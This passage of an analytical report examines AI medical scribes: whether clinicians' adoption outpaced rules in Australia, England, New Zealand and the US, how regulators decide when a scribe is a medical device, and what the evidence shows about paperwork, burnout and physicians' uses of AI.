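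For uses like the physiotherapist's, the first view seems right. She is rewording her own advice, she can judge the result at a glance, and no patient's details need to leave the clinic. The case for involving an employer is much stronger once someone puts identifiable information into a tool or lets it write in a record that others rely on. The 83% figure covers both kinds of use, so it doesn't measure how many of Heidi's respondents took a risk their employer should have managed.

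### Evidence of harm

Most of the evidence in these surveys shows how harm could happen, not how often it does. According to Yesil, three in four physicians had caught errors in AI output, but that figure doesn't show how many errors they missed or whether doctors with clear policies caught more. AI can also prevent mistakes. Philips (2026) reports that 39% of health professionals said it had caught or averted a possible error three or more times in the previous three months.

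*Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity tested popular general-purpose models in October 2026 and found that they gave wrong medication doses, some of them dangerous. Doximity's own dose-checking product did better. This supports the worry about doctors relying on whichever chatbot is on their phones. But Doximity was testing its competitors, and the test didn't include doctors, who might have recognised a dangerous dose.

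*Operating in the dark* cites IBM's finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper controls on access to AI. This figure alone does not show that the missing controls were to blame, because the rate could be nearly as high among organisations that had no incident. The same report puts the average cost of a security breach in health care at over $7.4 million in 2025, but that average includes breaches that did not involve AI.

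Harm from unauthorised tools is also unusually hard to count. A doctor who pasted a patient's history into a forbidden chatbot has a reason not to mention it if the resulting discharge summary is wrong. The hospital would then record the error as an ordinary mistake by the doctor.

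## The rules for AI scribes before and after the survey

A clinician whose employer has no AI policy must still follow national law and the rules of her profession. Yass Omar, Heidi's legal head, commented that regulation has yet to catch up. That is therefore a separate claim from the 83%, and official documents are a better way to check it than a survey.

Official rules on AI scribes differ in force. A law carries penalties for whoever it binds. A professional duty binds registered clinicians, who can lose their registration over a serious breach. Advice binds nobody, though a tribunal may consult it when deciding whether someone took proper care. It also matters whether a rule addresses the clinician, the employer or the company that sells the software. In May 2026, when Heidi ran the survey, these were the main rules in four countries:

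| | Law | Professional duty or health service requirement | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Privacy law, state laws on recording, device law for suppliers | Codes of conduct, with principles on AI since August 2024 | A national clinical guide since August 2025, and the GP college's guidance |
| England | Data protection law, device law for suppliers | NHS conditions for using scribes since June 2025 | NHS guidance since April 2025 |
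| New Zealand | Privacy law | – | Endorsement of particular scribes by a national advisory group in 2025 |
| United States | Federal health privacy law, a few state laws on AI | General duties of licensed clinicians | Guidance from the main hospital accreditor since September 2025 |

### Australia's rules for clinicians

The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) and a National Board for each profession register the country's doctors, nurses and many other clinicians. Ahpra and the boards have issued principles on using AI in practice, which cover accountability, understanding the tool, transparency about its use, informed consent, and ethical and legal issues. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia presented these principles to nurses and midwives in *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies*, dated 22 August 2024.

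The principles apply practitioners' existing duties under their codes of conduct to AI, so they created no new offence. The codes cover every registered practitioner, so a psychologist who signs an AI-written note without reading it could face a complaint whether or not her clinic has a policy on AI.

Heidi launched its scribe six months before the principles appeared, so its first Australian users started ahead of them, but many later users started afterwards. The first of newsGP's two polls, taken in the month the principles were published, found 22% using scribes. If the rise to 40% by November 2025 is a fair guide, at least 45% of the users in the second poll had started after the principles came out, and that share has probably grown since.

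The Privacy Act 1988 covers even a one-person private practice, because its small-business exemption doesn't extend to health services. It governs what a physiotherapist does with her patients' details, including sending them to a scribe company's servers, but it doesn't provide a test of the resulting note's quality.

In August 2025, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care published its *AI clinical use guide* (2025), which sets out what clinicians should consider before, during and after using an AI tool. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners has also published guidance on scribes, according to *‘Little oversight’: Officials air AI scribe worries* (Attwooll, 2026).

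Australian clinicians therefore had rules in May 2026, though mostly general ones. This is compatible with 85% of the Australian respondents having no formal guidance, because a physiotherapist who knew Ahpra's principles could truthfully have been one of them if her clinic had told her nothing. For this group, the more accurate complaint is that employers had not passed the rules on, or had not turned them into instructions about particular tools.

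Omar's comment fits the rules for products better. Attwooll reports on a government briefing note prepared for a parliamentary hearing in February 2026. Officials wrote in it that many AI products, including scribes, fell outside the medical device framework and "have little oversight". Clinicians were answerable to a regulator for their clinical notes, but the software's supplier often was not.

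### From transcript to diagnosis

Whether medical device regulations apply to a scribe company depends on what its software is for. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now explain the boundary in much the same way. Eight worked examples in the Australian guidance closely match examples in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026.

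In the earlier example of the woman who hurt her knee gardening, her GP's scribe might gain new functions one at a time. At first it only transcribes the consultation, so it has no medical purpose of its own and is not a medical device.

Next, the software summarises the consultation as three weeks of pain on the left side, mild swelling and full range of movement. Both regulators treat this as administration too, provided that the GP reviews the summary and the software isn't intended to add anything the GP and patient didn't discuss.

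Then an update adds a line at the bottom of the note, "possible torn cartilage, consider a scan". Neither the GP nor the patient had mentioned torn cartilage or a scan. The software is now intended to help with diagnosis, which makes it a medical device. If the GP had said aloud that she suspected torn cartilage and wanted a scan, the same line would have been ordinary documentation, because the idea would have come from her and not from the software.

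| What the software does | Device in Australia? | Device in Great Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | No | No |
| Summarises it for the GP to check | No | No |
| Matches "knee pain", which the GP said, to a clinical code | No | No |
| Summarises it, but the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests torn cartilage, which nobody mentioned | Yes, though possibly exempt from registration | Yes |
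| Orders a scan without asking the GP | Yes | Yes |

Both agencies treat the fourth row differently from the second, although the software is identical, because they go by intended purpose, and a company's advertising is evidence of what it intends. They would also still regulate a button that suggests diagnoses if the maker printed "not for diagnosis" underneath.

Summarising is harder to classify than the table implies. Software that condenses ten minutes of talk has to decide that it matters that the knee locks and that the sister from Leeds doesn't. The Royal College of Physicians makes this objection in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice*, which calls scribes "inference machines" that apply judgements about relevance and meaning. If the summary omits the locking, a colleague reading it may not think of torn cartilage, even though the software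 suggested nothing.

The TGA has partly adopted that view, but only for patient records. Its example of an unregulated letter-writing scribe includes the condition that the software doesn't determine what is relevant in the patient's electronic record. The matching British example has no such condition. A scribe that searched twenty years of records and chose to mention an old ligament injury in the referral letter might therefore count as a device in Australia but not in Britain. It isn't obvious why choosing what matters from a record should be clinical work if doing the same with a conversation is clerical.

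Hallucinations alone don't make an AI scribe a medical device, because the MHRA holds that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. This applies even when the scribe adds clinical content that nobody stated, such as "no previous injury". The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the known risk of hallucination through design before they resort to warnings.

In Australia, the supplier of a scribe that counts as a medical device must enter it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling it. Software that only makes recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from this step, but only if it does not replace clinical judgement or analyse information from another medical device, and shows how it arrived at each recommendation. The supplier of exempt software must still notify the TGA and meet its safety and performance principles. In Great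 Britain, devices fall into classes from I to III according to risk, and an outside body must certify those in class IIa and above. Northern Ireland follows the European Union's device regulation, which classifies software differently.

### Eight of the twelve most popular scribes

Australian officials had known for some time that scribes might qualify as medical devices. In a 2025 report that Attwooll quotes, the TGA said users had described scribes that "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond what the clinician had said. newsGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* reports that some developers would not accept that their software was a medical device.

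The TGA then reviewed the market, and Heidi's survey took place during that review. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports the outcome, published in October. The TGA identified around 100 suppliers, sent them a voluntary questionnaire, received 40 responses and then examined the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed more investigation and two were probably not devices. Heidi's scribe was one of the 12, but that doesn't mean it was one of the eight. The TGA had told newsGP in July that it does not comment on individual products.

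The TGA also found that some suppliers, including some behind the country's most popular scribes, may never have considered the device rules. Yet in its guidance, the TGA asks clinicians to assess regularly whether a scribe's purpose makes it a medical device, whether it is on the register and whether an update has changed the answer. That seems a lot to ask of GPs, who would have to settle a legal question between appointments.

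The TGA's guidance has become more detailed. GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* summarises an earlier version, which contrasted software that only transcribes and translates with software that analyses or interprets. Read literally, that version left it unclear which group included software that writes summaries. The current version lists summarising as an administrative function and adds worked examples.

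The law has not changed, and the government doesn't plan to change it. Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, told a Sydney conference in August that the existing regulations were fit for purpose and flexible enough. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) quotes her as saying the review had "moved into compliance action" against companies whose scribes worked as medical devices without approval. She also criticised a lack of monitoring once the products were in use.

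This timing complicates the idea that adoption simply overtook regulation. Well before May 2026, the law already treated a scribe that suggests diagnoses as a medical device, but the regulator had spent the previous year mostly educating suppliers. *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a TGA presentation (Harradine, 2026), reports that 78% of respondents to a consultation that closed in October 2024 called the information about AI on the TGA's website inadequate. The consultation drew only 53 formal responses, many presumably from organisations with a stake in the rules. If they struggled to find out which rules applied, an ordinary clinic probably had more trouble.

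### A strict rule in England, later relaxed

England had more specific rules than Australia when Heidi ran its survey, and has since loosened one of them. In February 2025, the MHRA published ambiguous guidance on digital mental health tools. In its commentary *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, the law firm Burges Salmon interprets the agency's earlier position as treating software as a medical device if its consultation summaries went into a patient's electronic record, as nearly every useful scribe's do.

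NHS England followed with its own guidance on 27 April 2025, including an overview for executives and board members titled *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* (2025). In June it wrote to NHS organisations to stop them using non-compliant scribes. SSLMCs, the body for local medical committees that represent GPs in Surrey and Sussex, told its practices that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I device status. The provider also had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection impact assessment before using one.

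Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that the letter placed liability for a non-compliant scribe on "the local NHS trust, primary care practice or individual clinicians". A GP who started using an unapproved scribe that summer was therefore breaching policy rather than moving ahead of it, whether or not anyone had shown her the letter.

*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, describes a November 2025 check of 118 scribes available to clinicians in the UK. Nine claimed Class I status, and the other 109 (92%) had not claimed what NHS England required of any scribe that wrote summaries. The share of clinicians who used those 109 products could be much lower than 92%, because the nine may include the most popular ones. Still, a doctor who picked a scribe from an internet search had a good chance of finding one that the NHS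 had told its organisations not to use.

*New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, by the law firm Bristows, calls NHS England's account of the device regulations "contentious" and argues that it compounded the confusion of February 2025. In May 2026, the health service's instruction in England was clear, but it rested on a disputed reading of the law.

The MHRA settled the dispute two weeks after Heidi published its survey, in a joint letter with NHS England titled *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). They confirmed that scribes intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians called this a departure from the earlier rule, which it said required suppliers to have Class I registration to appear on the NHS's list of self-certified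 scribes.

Class I registration never proved that anyone independent had checked a scribe's notes for accuracy, because an outside body doesn't have to certify a Class I device. But a device manufacturer must monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, as the current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* explains. A company whose scribe only summarises no longer has those duties under device law. This matters if a scribe starts dropping the word "not" from notes across forty hospitals, since the company would be the first to see the pattern.

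Every supplier of digital products to the NHS must still produce a clinical safety case, whether or not the product is a medical device. An organisation that uses a scribe must do its own safety and data protection assessments, train its staff and audit the notes. Trial projects can't last more than four months or be used to avoid the rules. NHS England checks only that companies on the supplier list have completed the paperwork and does not endorse any of them, so the list is a weaker safeguard than it may sound.

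Nearly all of these rules address organisations. NHS England says its guidance is not meant for individuals who want to use tools without their workplace's supervision. A nurse who downloads a scribe to her own phone gets little practical help from it, although the June 2025 letter could make her liable. A lack of national rules can't explain why 65% of respondents in Heidi's NHS survey had largely relied on their own initiative. Some of their employers may not have passed the rules on, and the first three Midlands trusts did not have their approved scribe until May 2026.

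### An endorsed scribe in New Zealand

New Zealand gave more direct guidance on which tool to use. Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals, has an expert group that advises on AI and algorithms. The group endorsed Heidi's scribe in 2025 and conditionally endorsed three others, according to slides by the legal scholar Megan Prictor.

The endorsement gives hospital clinicians a recommended tool, one of the three things that Heidi's 83% supposedly lacked, but it isn't a law and doesn't certify that each note will be right. On the strict reading of that figure, an emergency doctor in Auckland who knew that her hospital provided Heidi could not have been counted in it. GPs are in a different position because most work in private practices, which have to decide for themselves whether to follow the group's advice.

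New Zealand's Health Information Privacy Code applied to both public hospitals and private practices well before scribes arrived. Public hospitals therefore had general rules and specific advice about ten months before the survey, so the claim that adoption ran ahead of policy fits them poorly. It may fit private practices better.

### Privacy law and state rules in the United States

The main federal rule for American clinicians was the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Under its privacy and security rules, a hospital or practice must have a contract with any company that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf, and the contract must limit what the company may do with that information. The hospital or practice must also assess the security risks and train its staff in its privacy procedures.

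This rules out many of the ways doctors might use a chatbot. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal account without such a contract usually puts her employer in breach, even if the employer has never mentioned AI. But HIPAA doesn't set a standard for how accurate an AI-written note must be, and it applies to scribes only because it applies to every company that handles such data.

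In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It asks hospitals to set up AI policies, train staff, monitor tools in use and report safety problems. Most American clinicians say they lack these measures or don't know about them. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it in May 2026 without endangering its accreditation.

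State laws cover related problems. California requires a notice on AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review its output and tell patients they are using it. Illinois restricts AI in psychotherapy and requires written consent before a therapist uses it to record or transcribe a session. A family doctor who used an AI scribe for ordinary notes in a state without such a law had only HIPAA, general rules on medical records and state recording law to follow.

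American device law draws a boundary similar to the Australian one. Since 2016 it has excluded administrative software, as well as some software that makes recommendations if the clinician can independently review the basis for them. The United States had only general binding rules, and following the more specific advice was optional. Of the four countries, it is where "ahead of policy" is closest to accurate for scribes, because so much depended on whether each employer chose to write a policy.

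### Software that carries out tasks

Regulators took well over a year to clarify the line between writing and advising, and products such as Heidi II already go beyond writing. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA write that scribes are likely to support more advanced actions, such as ordering medicines or diagnostic tests.

Both regulators give the example of an agent that saves its transcript to the patient's record without review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them. Such an agent is plainly a medical device, but it is an easy case because it does three questionable things at once. Most products will probably do only one of them, or do all three but stop for approval.

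A scribe that gives clinical advice is a medical device even if a clinician approves its output. The scribe that suggested torn cartilage was one, although the GP could delete the suggestion. A summary, however, counts as administrative if a clinician reviews it.

An agent might book a follow-up appointment for the knee patient. If the GP had said "come back in two weeks", the agent is doing a receptionist's job. If it works out from the transcript that she should return in two weeks, the diary entry is the same, but the agent has produced a follow-up recommendation that the clinician did not make, which the TGA lists among the functions of a medical device.

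Searching a practice's list for patients due a blood test raises a similar difficulty. Filtering patients by a date that a doctor has entered is administrative. An agent that reads patients' notes and ranks the patients by how urgently they need the test would be prioritising them, which the TGA treats as a sign of a medical device. An agent that takes instructions in plain language could do either, depending on what the doctor typed.

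The British guidance partly covers this. The MHRA notes that the flexible technology behind scribes lets manufacturers add more complex uses quickly, and expects them to reconsider a product's status with every change. It also says that misuse by a customer doesn't automatically give a product a new purpose. The manufacturer of an agent that accepts almost any request has to decide which requests count as misuse and build the software to refuse them. NHS England also warns in its guidance that doctors may unintentionally prompt a scribe to produce a diagnosis.

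In Australia, if an update makes a scribe a medical device, the developer must either stop supplying it until it is on the register, remove the new function or qualify for the exemption. An agent that orders tests on its own is very unlikely to qualify, because the exemption covers only software that makes recommendations and leaves the judgement to a clinician. Harradine lists reviews of chatbots and of software that suppliers have declared exempt as the TGA's next steps, so suppliers may later have to defend the status of some products that pass today.

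### Clearer rules or stricter ones

Omar's call for regulation to catch up had some basis in both of Heidi's home countries, Britain and Australia. British suppliers had faced conflicting signals since February 2025, and other Australian companies complained of the same problem. In The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, a representative of Best Practice, which makes software for GP clinics, asked for "clearer guardrails". She argued that a scribe that lists treatment options isn't deciding anything, because the doctor still chooses.

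The TGA has since answered that argument, and its answer went against the vendors. It says a scribe that suggests a treatment is a device, though it may be exempt from registration. In Britain, clarity helped suppliers by freeing ordinary scribes from device law, and the trade body techUK welcomed it in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). A company can therefore sincerely ask for clear rules without asking for more duties, and hospital managers who hear such calls should find out whether it wants those too.

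BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates objected that the British decision leaves clinicians to judge the accuracy of these products without training. The Royal College of Physicians warned that responsibility for errors would fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts, and called for systems to detect harm. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that England's health safety investigators have opened an inquiry into scribes, which could show whether these concerns are justified.

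The college's argument about responsibility is stronger than its prediction that leaving scribes outside device law will produce a patchwork of tools that can't connect to patient records. NHS England tells its organisations to buy scribes that connect to their record systems, whatever the products' regulatory status, and a buyer can enforce that through the contract. A hospital can also write incident reporting into a contract, but a small practice on a free or cheap plan doesn't have the bargaining power to do so.

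Critics in Australia have proposed a narrower rule that would require vendors to notify practitioners when they change what a scribe does, as described in Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*. It would cost little and address a weakness in every system that relies on users' vigilance. Clinicians in Australia and boards in England are supposed to watch for new functions that alter a product's legal status. But if the vendor doesn't tell her, a GP may not learn that her scribe has begun to suggest diagnoses until one appears in a patient's note.

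## Whether paperwork and burnout drive adoption

Clinicians can resent paperwork without being burned out, and can start using AI for reasons unrelated to either. Much of the coverage presents paperwork, burnout and AI adoption as linked. In the longer July announcement, Heidi reports that documentation is the heaviest administrative task for 88% of respondents, adds "That burden is what's driving adoption", and then gives figures on how often respondents use AI. Pennic also cites burnout and writes that clinicians turned to AI "out of sheer operational necessity". Mitchell writes more cautiously that the findings suggest paperwork is the main driver in Australia.

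These accounts make three claims: that documentation is a heavy burden, that it causes burnout, and that clinicians adopt AI to escape it. Heidi's published results directly address only the first. The company has not reported asking respondents why they started using AI, or measuring their burnout on any standard scale. The closest result is that 73% say AI helps them sustain a longer career, but that is an opinion about what AI does for them now, and a clinician who first tried a scribe out of curiosity could share it.

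The 88% figure also doesn't show how much time documentation takes, only that it ranks first among administrative tasks. A dermatologist with 20 minutes of notes a day and a GP with three hours would both name documentation if every other task took less time. Firmin-Guion adds that specialty, country and years in practice don't change the answer. If so, the answer can't explain why some respondents use AI more than others. Veterans are more likely than newcomers to use it daily, although both groups apparently name documentation about equally often. Heidi could test its explanation by checking whether frequent users name documentation more often than people who rarely use AI.

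### What burnout is and how researchers measure it

*Digital Mindfulness Training for Burnout Reduction in Physicians* quotes the World Health Organization's definition of burnout as exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. The stress can come from any source at work, such as paperwork, night shifts or a bullying manager.

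Most researchers measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Its version for health care has 22 statements, and respondents rate how often each applies, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). Nine statements cover exhaustion, five cover depersonalisation (the inventory's term for cynicism) and eight cover accomplishment. *Unraveling the interconnectedness between physician burnout and symptoms of depression, anxiety*, a study of Chinese psychiatrists, uses common thresholds and counts a doctor as burned out at 27 or more of 54 points for exhaustion, or 10 or more of 30 for depersonalisation. A psychiatrist who answered 3, "a few times a month", to every statement about exhaustion would score 27 and count as burned out.

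Other researchers use different thresholds for burnout. The review *Prevalence and correlates of depression, anxiety, and burnout among physicians* covers 65 studies of burnout, 45 of which used the Maslach inventory or a variation of it. Some counted anyone with a poor score on one of its three dimensions, while others required poor scores on all three. An exhausted GP who still cares about her patients and feels good at her job would count as burned out in some of these studies but not in others.

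Some surveys measure burnout with a single question, which takes less of a busy doctor's time. The *Mini Z 2.0 Survey* (2026), which Mark Linzer's team at Hennepin Healthcare in Minneapolis created, has one question on burnout and others on stress and working conditions. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health research foundation, also used one question on burnout in *The Causes and Impacts of Burnout Among Primary Care Physicians*, its 2025 survey of 10,895 doctors in ten countries. Doctors chose from five answers, ranging from "I enjoy my work" to feeling "completely burned out", and the foundation counted the three worst as burnout.

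The latest rates from large surveys are for 2025. *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026) reports the American Medical Association's (AMA) figures for doctors, and *Latest data shows 28.6% burnout rate among resident physicians* (Garvey, 2026) reports those for doctors in training. Becker's Hospital Review's *More than 2 in 5 US primary care physicians report burnout* gives the exact national rates from the Commonwealth Fund's survey.

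| Survey | Respondents | Burned out in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AMA | Nearly 19,000 US physicians | 41.9% |
| AMA | More than 3,000 US doctors in training | 28.6% |
| Commonwealth Fund | US primary care physicians | 43% |
| Commonwealth Fund | Primary care physicians in Canada and in New Zealand | 38% in each |

The AMA put the burnout rate among physicians at 48.2% in 2023, and the rate has fallen since. But its data come from 106 organisations that chose to measure their doctors' wellbeing, 34 of which hold an AMA award for supporting it, so the average American doctor may be worse off. *Doctors say they feel pressured to prioritize corporate interests over patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports a survey by a doctors' lobby group that found burnout rising as more doctors worked for corporations.

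### How long the paperwork takes

Researchers can measure documentation time from the logs of electronic patient records, which list the time and user for each action. They add up the minutes and leave out long pauses. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* stopped counting after one minute of inactivity and found that 19 emergency physicians spent a median of 1.3 hours in the record after a shift, ranging from 0 to 5.3 hours.

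Two common measures of after-hours work are "pajama time", which usually means work done on evenings, nights and weekends, and time worked outside a doctor's scheduled hours. If a clinic ends at three and the doctor writes notes until five, those two hours normally count only towards the second. According to *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists*, 71 specialists at a hospital in Alberta averaged about 24 to 40 minutes of pajama time a day and 32 to 55 minutes outside scheduled hours, depending on specialty and workload. Both rose between 2019 and 2022.

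Time in the record is not all spent on notes. An AMA article on primary care physicians reports how many minutes each activity gained per eight hours of scheduled appointments, and by what percentage. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate totals:

| Activity | Minutes before | Minutes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 126 | 129 | +2.9 |
| Inbox | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Reviewing records | 55 | 63 | +7.2 |
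| Orders | 39 | 62 | +23.1 |
| All record work | 364 | 392 | +28.4 |

Time spent on the four activities grew by more than the total did, so time spent on something else must have fallen. Notes took up the most time, about a third of all record work, but that time hardly grew. Most of the increase came from ordering tests and treatments and answering messages, which software that only writes up consultations doesn't do.

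A study of AI scribes at five American hospitals suggests a similar documentation burden. RheumNow (2026) reports that clinicians saved 16 minutes of documentation a day, or 10%, so they must have started from about 160 minutes. The burden also differs greatly between specialties. Becker's ASC Review's *Specialties that spend the most, least time on EHRs* reports that infectious disease specialists spend 8.4 hours in the record for every eight hours with patients, primary care physicians 7.3 and anaesthetists 2.5. Documentation may still be the heaviest administrative task in every specialty, as Heidi claims.

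Doctors may overestimate how much time they spend on paperwork. *Four minutes for a patient, twenty seconds for a relative*, an older study at a German university hospital, found that documentation took 21.5% of ward doctors' working hours when observers timed them. The doctors had guessed 35%. If respondents in the NHS survey overestimated by the same proportion, their 1.3 hours of administration on top of a full day would be about 48 minutes, which is still four hours a week.

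These figures support the claim that documentation is a heavy burden, at least for doctors in primary care. It is less clear whether the burden is growing. In the NHS survey, four in five respondents said their administrative work had grown. But *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork* (Zhang, 2026) cites Commonwealth Fund data showing that the share of primary care physicians unhappy with their administrative workload fell by 20 to 28 percentage points in Canada, Australia and New Zealand between 2022 and 2025.

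### Heidi's figure of 8.7 hours a week

When Heidi launched Heidi II in September 2026, it wrote that administration takes the average doctor 8.7 hours a week, or 16.6% of working time. It presented this as evidence that administration was taking up a growing share of clinical time worldwide, and linked to a paper by Steffie Woolhandler and David Himmelstein.

CUNY SPH's *Paperwork consumes one-sixth of US physicians’ time and erodes morale* (2014) summarises that paper. Both numbers match, but they come from a 2008 survey of 4,720 US physicians, so the data were 18 years old when Heidi used them in the present tense. They also describe only one country. The researchers blamed much of the problem on the US insurance system and pointed out that Canadian doctors spent far less time on administration.

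The figure also leaves out most of what an AI scribe does. The researchers counted billing, obtaining insurance approvals, managing staff and finances, and negotiating contracts, but excluded writing chart notes, communicating with other doctors and ordering laboratory tests. A doctor who saved an hour a day on notes would still spend 8.7 hours a week on administration by this definition.

The mismatch is smaller for Heidi II than for the scribe, since an agent might help with an insurance form. Doctors' paperwork surely takes more than 8.7 hours once notes are included. epocrates' *EHR workload surge persists post COVID-19* (2025) describes a study of 280,712 American physicians in which primary care doctors' time in the electronic health record rose from 10.6 hours a week in 2019 to 11.3 in 2022. Heidi could have cited that study instead for a larger, newer figure that includes notes.

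### Whether documentation causes burnout

Clinicians with more paperwork tend to be more burned out. Becker's Hospital Review's *79% of nurses lose time to unproductive charting* reports a KLAS survey of 80,147 American nurses in which those with the heaviest documentation burden were significantly more likely to report burnout. In *Physicians’ Complex Relationships With Health Information Technology and Burnout*, 1,245 Ontario physicians averaged 14 hours a week on administration related to patient care, and those hours were associated with burnout from technology. Woolhandler and Himmelstein found that very dissatisfied doctors spent 20.6% of their time on administration and very satisfied ones 16.1%.

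All three results come from surveys that measured paperwork and burnout at the same time, so they don't show which came first. An exhausted doctor may write slowly and finish her notes late at night. Understaffing could also cause both problems, because a nurse with too many patients has more charting to do and more reason to be exhausted. And someone who is already burned out may overestimate how long the paperwork takes.

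*Electronic Health Record-Related Burnout* avoids that last problem by using logs. It describes a small before-and-after study of a project to help clinicians with a new record system. Among those in internal and family medicine, 16 of 19 did more than an hour of after-hours record work, compared with 4 of 33 in other specialties. Yet the internal and family medicine group was no more likely to report burnout related to the record. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also collected the burnout answers before the project but the logs afterwards.

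Changes in burnout over time suggest that paperwork can't be its only cause. *Changes in Burnout and Satisfaction With Work-Life Integration in Physicians* (Shanafelt, West and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of American physicians that used similar methods over 12 years. The share with at least one symptom of burnout was 45.5% in 2011, 54.4% in 2014, 43.9% in 2017, 38.2% in 2020, 62.8% in 2021 and 45.2% in 2023. Primary care doctors' time in the record grew by only 6.5% between 2019 and 2022, far too little to explain a rise in burnout of nearly 25 points between 2020 and 2021. The pandemic is a much more likely cause. Most of the later recovery came before Heidi launched its scribe in February 2024.

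A controlled study would be better evidence. Physicians Practice (2025) describes one in which 41 physicians received protected time in their schedules and 89 in another network did not. In the first group, after-hours record use fell by nearly 25 minutes a week, and use on non-working days fell by nearly 29. An employer can therefore reduce evening paperwork without AI, though this doesn't prove that anyone feels less exhausted. Trials that give an AI scribe to some clinicians and not others test the link between paperwork and exhaustion more directly, but a scribe also changes parts of a consultation other than the time spent writing.

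### Other reasons for burnout

The Commonwealth Fund asked burned-out primary care physicians for the main reason, and the answers differed sharply by country. More than two in five in the United States, Canada, Germany and Switzerland cited administration. In Sweden, nearly half cited the number of patients or the complexity of their conditions. About a third in Britain and Australia said they didn't feel valued.

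The Australian result matters most for Heidi's claim because Australians made up 42% of its sample. Of these, 92% named documentation as their top administrative burden. Yet only about one in five burned-out Australian GPs in the Commonwealth Fund's survey blamed administration for their burnout. Both results can be true, since a GP may find documentation her worst administrative burden and still be burned out mainly because she feels undervalued. The foundation drew its samples at random from lists of doctors, which is an advantage over Heidi's website sample. However, some response rates were as low as 6%, and some of the burned-out groups were small.

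Even when administration is the main reason for burnout, writing notes is only part of the administrative work. EMARKETER's *Nearly half of US primary care doctors report burnout* reports that 44% of burned-out American doctors blamed administrative tasks above all. More of them had a problem with time spent on insurance claims (65%) than on documenting visits (57%). Since 43% of American primary care physicians were burned out, about 19% of all American primary care physicians were burned out and blamed administration above all.

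Hospital doctors have other complaints too. Berg reports that physicians who described their stress to the AMA mainly cited ineffective record systems, poor support from leaders, too few staff and excessive administration. In Berg's *Best way to improve physician well-being?*, 10.7% named pay. *A quarter of physicians eye the exit* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which lack of respect was the top reason for wanting to leave. *Mental health gap widens between employed and independent physicians* (Hughes, 2026), by contrast, names workload and administrative burden as the main sources of doctors' distress.

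Documentation probably contributes to burnout, and in North America it may be part of the largest single cause. But the evidence doesn't support treating burnout and paperwork as interchangeable, especially in Australia.

### What physicians use AI for

If escaping paperwork were the main motive, one might expect paperwork to be the most common use. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, it was not. These are the seven uses for which the association published the share of physicians in both years:

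| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | +26 |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Documenting billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% | +7 |
| Summarising patients' charts | 12% | 28% | +16 |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | +10 |
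| Translation | 14% | 18% | +4 |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% | +5 |

Research summaries grew fastest, moving from fourth place to first. The category closest to an AI scribe's work grew by only seven points. Someone who looks up the current treatment for gout wants to know the answer. Getting it quickly also saves time, but it doesn't reduce the notes left to write that evening.

The table understates paperwork in one respect, because the association split it into several categories. One physician might use AI for discharge instructions but not visit notes, and another might do the reverse. The share who used AI for at least one kind of paperwork is therefore at least 30%, and could be as high as 72%, the share who named any use. The association could find the exact figure by counting each of those physicians once.

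The AI tools physicians use also depend on what they can get. A doctor can open a research tool on her phone, but a scribe that writes into the hospital's record usually needs the hospital's cooperation. The association found that 57% to 58% of physicians were enthusiastic about documentation uses that only 28% had in their practice, so many may want help with paperwork and not yet have it. Asked how AI could affect wellbeing and burnout, 73% of physicians chose less administrative work, but nearly as many (70%) chose handing over some clinical tasks. These are expectations, so they don't show why physicians started using AI.

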